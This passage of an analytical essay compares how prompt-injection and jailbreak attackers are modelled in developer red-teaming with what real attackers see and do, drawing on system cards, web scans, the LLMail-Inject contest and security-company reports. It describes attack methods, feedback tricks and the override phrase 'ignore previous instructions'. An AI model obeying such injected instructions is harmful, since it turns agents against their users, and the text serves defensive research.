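Reporting both figures is useful because either can mislead by itself. In coding, the attacker succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in a third of the scenarios, though only 0.56% of attempts worked. In computer use, the 0.54% average doesn't describe any single scenario, because the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts all came from one. The attack worked about 7.5% of the time in that scenario and never in the other 13.

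The coding test is also less permissive than it sounds, because Gray Swan optimised the attacker on an earlier set of models and Anthropic then transferred it to the new ones. Anthropic doesn't say whether the attacker also adapts to the new model during its 200 attempts. If the attacker doesn't adapt, some of the improvement over Opus 4.8 may have the same cause as the fall from 92% to 18% on Gemini. Anthropic also doesn't say whether Shade can read the target's reasoning, so readers can't compare its feedback with that of OpenAI's attacker.

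A separate benchmark in the card uses 1,130 fixed attacks from a public competition, chosen partly because they worked on several models. It ranks Mythos 5 as safer than Sonnet 5, while the browser test ranks them the other way round. With the fixed attacks, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5. In the browser test without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded on Mythos 5 and 0.93% on Sonnet 5. The tests also use different tasks, so the attacks may not explain the whole difference. But a developer that ran only the fixed benchmark would have picked the model that was more vulnerable in the browser test.

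Later cards also feature the fixed benchmark's results prominently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on this benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

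Anthropic's jailbreak test for Opus 5 gives the attacker feedback much closer to what an outsider would see. The attacker is a model without safeguards that tries to get help with cyberattacks. It can call the target 400 times, sees when a safeguard has blocked it, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation. A program then checks whether the attack works. Anthropic describes the success rate as very low. Outside testers did little better. Trajectory Labs completed one task in roughly 100 hours, 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours, and Gray Swan's automated attacker completed none with 150 attempts per task.

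### The case for privileged access

The simplest argument for giving an attacker more information is that it can find flaws faster. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that white-box attacks are more efficient than black-box ones and more reliable at finding rare failures. Speed matters because developers have limited time to test before release, whereas attackers can keep searching for as long as the product exists. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be 'solved' for browser agents*. If so, developers will need to keep finding and fixing vulnerabilities before outsiders find them.

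Privileged access can also substitute for better attack methods that outsiders don't have yet. In 2025, government testers who could see classifier scores found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's safeguards. By February 2026, the UK institute could find one automatically with pass/fail feedback. The safeguards changed in between, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it fits the idea that an attacker with more access can reveal weaknesses that outsiders will later learn to find.

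The third argument concerns tests that find nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its agent has a serious flaw. If its attacker would find such a flaw only 20% of the time, a failed search lowers that chance to 44%:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

If a flaw has a 50% chance of existing, and an attacker that would find it 90% of the time fails to find it, that chance falls to about 9%. Casper and colleagues likewise say that resistance to white-box attacks gives greater assurance.

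But a developer can't assume that the attacker will use its access well. Beam Search had probabilities from Gemini 2.5 and still found no successful attacks in a setting where TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time. The developer could estimate how often an attacker finds flaws by trying it on models with known flaws. The general case for white-box attacks is also weaker for text than for images, since gradients often add little to a text search. White-box access has other uses, such as studying a model's internal activity or retraining it to reveal hidden abilities.

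Casper and colleagues also call for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, training data and internal test results. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic shared details of their safeguards with government testers. To reduce the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on a model without being able to copy its weights.

### Attacks that outsiders might never find

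Fixing every flaw that a privileged attacker finds could be a poor use of effort. Google's training almost eliminated Beam Search attacks, which few outsiders could have developed without the model's probabilities. In the calendar test, the training made little difference to TAP, which an outsider could run. Google trained on attacks from all three programs, so it didn't intend this difference. A developer that judged its progress by Beam Search would have overestimated how much the training protected its users.

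Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much protection Gemini gained against other kinds of attack, because they used the same three attack programs for training and testing. A broader fix may help more. In the calendar test, adding a warning not to reveal private information cut TAP's success rate on Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%, without any special training. The rate on Gemini 2.5 with the warning was slightly lower, at 6.2%. The researchers caution that the warning probably suits their simple test too well, and that it could stop users from sharing information when they want to.

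Outsiders may also find the same attack without seeing any reasoning. The resignation email was ordinary text that somebody might have thought of anyway. To judge how urgent a fix is, a developer could rerun its attacker with only the feedback that outsiders get and see whether it finds the same weakness. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic report no such comparison in their accounts of these tests.

A developer also can't use a success rate from privileged testing to predict how many users will suffer an attack. Google assumed that Gemini always opened the planted message, left out the protections around the deployed model, and reported the best injection from each search. Anthropic likewise chose browser scenarios in which the agent always sees the attack. These choices raise the rate, but a real attacker may write more inventive injections than the automated attacker does, or may send the same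 injection to a million people.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits because their results match how the system behaves in practice. That is true of the outputs an auditor observes, but an auditor who tries only a few hundred inputs may never find the one that matters. Casper and colleagues want to know whether such an input exists, which a black-box test often can't establish. Both papers are compatible with testing twice. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their access so that readers can interpret the results.

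Testers with privileged access can also estimate what their results mean for outsiders. By the end of its work with OpenAI in 2025, the UK institute's team could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after triggering many moderation flags. OpenAI expects that so many flags would normally get an attacker banned before the attack was ready.

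## Records of what real attackers see and do

Most of the automated attackers described so far belong to researchers or developers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues from three industry cases that criminals mostly do not run similar searches and get by with simple tricks instead. None of the cases involved a chatbot, but researchers still cite the argument.

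### Spam, phishing and a contest

On Facebook, a spammer had to get past four layers of defence. The first checked for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth checked the content of a post. Spammers usually couldn't tell which layer had blocked them, and the same post could get different responses, so their feedback was close to pass/fail but noisier. The first layer also blocked the rapid, repeated attempts that an automated search needs.

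The second case concerned phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. A security company's detector had marked 9,174 pages from July 2022 as uncertain. Apruzzese and colleagues looked through about half of them, until they had 100 that seemed designed to evade the detector. The attackers had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, and altered company names or left them out. To learn the detector's verdict, the attackers would have had to subscribe to the security company's product, open their own page and wait to see whether it ended up on a blocklist.

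The researchers thought these tricks were unlikely to come from gradient calculations, but acknowledged they couldn't be certain without asking the attackers. The sample is also limited because it contains only pages the detector could not classify with confidence. The detector would have confidently labeled a page that fooled it completely as safe, so the analysts would never have seen it. The sample therefore probably lacks the best evasions, whatever method the attackers used to find them.

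The third case was a 2021 contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Each detector returned the probability that a page was phishing, so entrants had scalar feedback. Four teams beat every detector on every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The rules rewarded using fewer queries, and the winners dropped a plan to copy the detectors because it would have taken too many. They relied on their knowledge of web pages instead, and the work took two people 42 days. The entrant who used 608 queries worked alone and finished in 12 days.

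*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade systems that detect network intrusions. But attackers could still be running effective searches without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that someone could make random changes to a file and keep the best ones. In the experiments on language models, GCG did about as well with random swaps as with gradient-guided ones.

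### How many queries outsiders could send

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who worked on AI systems to compare researchers' assumptions with practice. White-box evasion, which requires access to the model, was possible on 4.1% of their systems, and black-box evasion on 34.6%. A quarter of respondents gave outsiders no access. Another 7.4% accepted outsiders' inputs without showing them the output, so an attacker would have had no direct feedback.

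The survey also covered query limits, which the researchers compared with the needs of 11 published black-box attacks.

| Queries an outsider could send | Share of surveyed systems | Published attacks that needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | None |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | None |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | None |
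| No answer | 19.1% | None |

Most of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few systems had a limit in that range. Companies tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. At most 16.7% of the systems would have allowed a search as long as the UK institute's attack on Anthropic's classifiers, which took 660,000 queries.

Grosse and colleagues left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and they finished collecting answers in July 2023. Their results are therefore a poor guide to chatbots, which are built to answer queries from outsiders.

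### What attackers on language models can see

A jailbreaker sees every reply, but what someone planting an injection sees depends on what they are trying to achieve.

| Attacker | Feedback from the real target |
|---|---|
| A user jailbreaking their own chat | Every reply |
| A business hiding text that asks AI search tools to recommend it | The tool's answer, whenever the owner asks it about the business |
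| A scammer hiding text for an AI system that reviews adverts | Whether the advert runs |
| A job applicant hiding text for an AI system that screens candidates | An invitation, a rejection or silence, perhaps weeks later |
| A thief hiding instructions for any agent that visits a web page | Money or data if the attack works, and nothing if it fails |

The business owner can rewrite the page and ask again, but the thief can't tell whether an agent ignored the instructions or never visited.

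### Injections on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions", and reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles. They confirmed injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one in 124,000. Searches of two databases of internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections.

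Many of the injections in the full collection were meant to stop AI systems from reusing a page or to expose automated visitors, and only 13 of the 15,387 aimed to steal data. In Common Crawl, site operators had added about 81% of the injections to their own sites.

The people who wrote the injections also showed little sign of having refined their wording. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and the most common one, which asks for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. When Khodayari and colleagues tested injections on 13 models, smaller models followed the injections up to 8% of the time if they received the page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. Anyone who had tried several versions on a current model would probably have found more effective wording.

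Google reached a similar view in April 2026. It searched Common Crawl for known phrases, had Gemini classify the matches, and had people check the results. Most were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to keep agents away or promote a business. An automated marketing tool seems to have written one of the promotional prompts. The few attempts at data theft were cruder than methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages.

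Security companies have found some more determined attackers. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described a scam page for "military glasses" that contained 24 injections aimed at AI systems that review adverts. The page's author hid them in different ways and labelled the methods in the code.

Trying many methods at once makes sense for an attacker who gets little feedback. If each injection had an independent 5% chance of working, at least one of the page's 24 would work 71% of the time. But a single suspicious injection might get the whole page rejected. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had gotten past a deployed ad reviewer. The page was also unusual, since about three-quarters of the pages in Unit 42's data held only one injection.

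In July 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reported two campaigns that the security company Zscaler had found. The attackers manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find pages with hidden instructions. One page posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Attackers like these can check their search ranking and will notice a payment, but they learn little when an instruction fails.

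There are some signs of automation. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes researchers at Forcepoint, another security company, who think templates shared across several sites suggest organised tools. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) also reports that criminals are developing tools to target agents. These tools might only fill in templates, though. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, and neither Google nor Unit 42 describes a criminal whose program scores its attempts and improves them.

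Jailbreaks leave a different kind of record, because the attempts take place in private chats that outsiders can't read. The wording that spreads in public is mostly wording that somebody thought worked, and some of it has ended up in injections on web pages. Unit 42 found injections in the style of "do anything now", a role-play jailbreak that ChatGPT users had passed around, and Khodayari and colleagues found jailbreak-style language in 43% of the injections they studied. An attacker who borrows such a phrase benefits from the feedback that earlier users got in their chats, although developers have had plenty of time to train their models against that phrase.

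### A contest in which nobody saw the replies

Unlike the web scans, competitions can record failed attempts as well as successful ones. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that put entrants in roughly the position of someone planting an injection. Each entrant wrote an email to a simulated user, whose AI assistant read it along with other messages. Entrants tried to make the assistant send an unauthorised email with the right content to the right address.

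After each attempt, entrants learned which objectives they had met: whether the assistant had retrieved their email, the email had escaped detection, the assistant had called the email tool, and the call had the correct address and content. They never saw the assistant's output. In the main phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, 292 teams made 370,724 attempts, of which less than 1% succeeded completely.

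| | Emails the defences missed | Emails the defences caught |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Address was also correct | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Content was also correct | 3,000 | 21,400 |

The assistant called the tool for 19% of the emails that the defences caught, but for only 4% of those they missed. Wording forceful enough to control the assistant also seems easier to detect. Entrants saw separate results for detection and the tool call, so they could tell which problem to fix. Pass/fail feedback alone wouldn't have let them distinguish an effective email that a detector had caught from a harmless one that had got through.

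We don't know how much this helped, because no group of entrants worked without it. A real attacker would receive the assistant's email if the attack succeeded, and otherwise would probably hear nothing. Entrants also knew how the defences worked and faced no penalty for failed attempts.

Even with these advantages, teams needed many attempts to succeed. The average number of attempts before a team's first success was 89 against a text classifier, 159 against TaskTracker (which looks for changes in a model's internal activity), and 506 against a language model that judged whether an email was an attack. These averages vary widely and leave out teams that never succeeded. When the task was to make GPT-4o-mini leak a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that tried to beat the text classifier succeeded, compared with 17% of those that tried to beat all the defences combined.

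The organisers strengthened the defences for a second phase, in which entrants made another 90,916 attempts. None beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had changed several defences at once, so they couldn't tell which change had helped most.

### How outsiders make up for missing feedback

The simplest way for attackers to get more feedback is to buy the product their victims use. Someone who wants to attack users of an email assistant can open an account, send injections to themselves and read the full text the assistant shows its user. They would get almost no feedback from attacking someone else's account. Testing on their own account also means that nobody except the provider has to see the failures.

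However, the victim's assistant may have other emails to read, an additional filter or a different system prompt, which can greatly raise or lower an attack's success rate. The provider might also ban the attacker's account before the attack is ready. A scammer also can't buy a private copy of some targets, such as an advertising platform's reviewer, which may be one reason to put 24 injections on a single page.

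If the target isn't available, an attacker can practise on an open-weight model, with unlimited queries and access to gradients. Hofer and colleagues note that there are significant barriers to transferring attacks from open models to frontier ones, so practising on an open model is probably more useful for discarding bad ideas than for perfecting a good one.

An injection can also reveal whether an agent followed it. Among the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, 598 were traps meant to make an agent contact an outside address or otherwise reveal itself. Another 2,499 were meant to make an AI system identify itself by including certain words in its output. Site owners mostly use these injections to detect bots, but an attacker could use the same method to get pass/fail feedback from strangers' agents.

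This feedback is slow because most agents don't obey. If 1% of visiting agents would follow an instruction, 200 visits would produce no report 13% of the time, and telling a slightly better version of the instruction from a worse one could take thousands of visits. A report is good evidence that an agent did something, but a missing report could mean that the agent refused, couldn't reach the address or never came.

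Attackers can also use other people's feedback. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 study the successful emails from the contest's second phase and sort their techniques into 12 families. The model then wrote 500 new emails without seeing any results from the targets. The emails triggered an unauthorised tool call 18% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% of the time on GPT-5.2. If each email had an independent 2% chance, sending 35 different ones would give an attacker about an even chance of at least one success. The test counted only tool calls, so a defence that also screened incoming email would lower these rates.

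### From "not observed" to "not a threat"

The case for ignoring sophisticated attacks has always been partly economic. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why anyone should prioritise adversarial examples when many more common attacks already got past detection. Attackers have no reason to pay for a search for adversarial examples while blurring a logo is enough to evade detection. This is a good argument about priorities, but it holds only while simple methods keep working and searches stay expensive.

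The field data are also a biased sample of attacks. A scan for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" finds injections that use them, which helps explain why 99% of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found tried to override the AI system's task. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) points out that a different list of phrases would find a different mix of injections. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound and warn that they may have missed disguised or non-English injections. Public archives also exclude private emails and documents, which many agents read.

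Suppose half of all injections were crude and half carefully refined, and a scan caught 50% of the crude ones and 1% of the refined ones. Refined injections would then make up only about 2% of what it found. These rates are invented, but the contest provides real ones. Its original text classifier caught 60% of the emails that triggered the tool in the first phase and 43% in the second, when a blocklist forced entrants to find new wording. A security company relying on this classifier would have recorded fewer than half of the later attacks. The language-model judge caught 97% of them, so the size of the bias depends heavily on the detector.

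One successful email in the contest was a chatty note from "Nate", who offered pizza and beer in return for sending a confirmation. It contained no obvious override, and the text doesn't show whether its author wrote it on the first attempt or the five-hundredth, so it is hard to tell from a successful attack whether a search produced it. The near-random filler that GCG produces would stand out, so its apparent absence is some evidence that attackers aren't using GCG. TAP produces readable text, and someone who found one of its injections on a web page could easily mistake it for a person's work.

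Better attacks can still succeed against a model that resists the crude ones seen today. In earlier agent benchmarks, which typically used fixed templates, at most 0.2% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their contest on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, 22.8% succeeded, even though the entrants had never practised on that model. The tasks also differed, so the wording of the attacks may not explain the whole gap.

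Searching has become easier. An average of 506 attempts is a lot of work for a person but very little for a language model, and Google's tests of Gemini showed how cheap automated injection attacks can be. *AutoPI* (2026) describes a method that turns a benchmark's fixed injections into adaptive attacks by using a language model to explore alternatives to the original text. A criminal with a collection of old templates could do something similar. Google says attackers have begun to automate their operations with AI agents, though that doesn't necessarily mean they are automating the search for better injections. Google also expects injections to become more common and more sophisticated.

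Providers can best tell whether such searches are happening. An attacker who practises on a hosted model leaves a series of similar failed attempts in the provider's logs, possibly spread over many accounts. A scan of public material can find only the version the attacker published. If the attacker practised on a privately run open-weight model, the provider would see nothing until the finished attack arrived.
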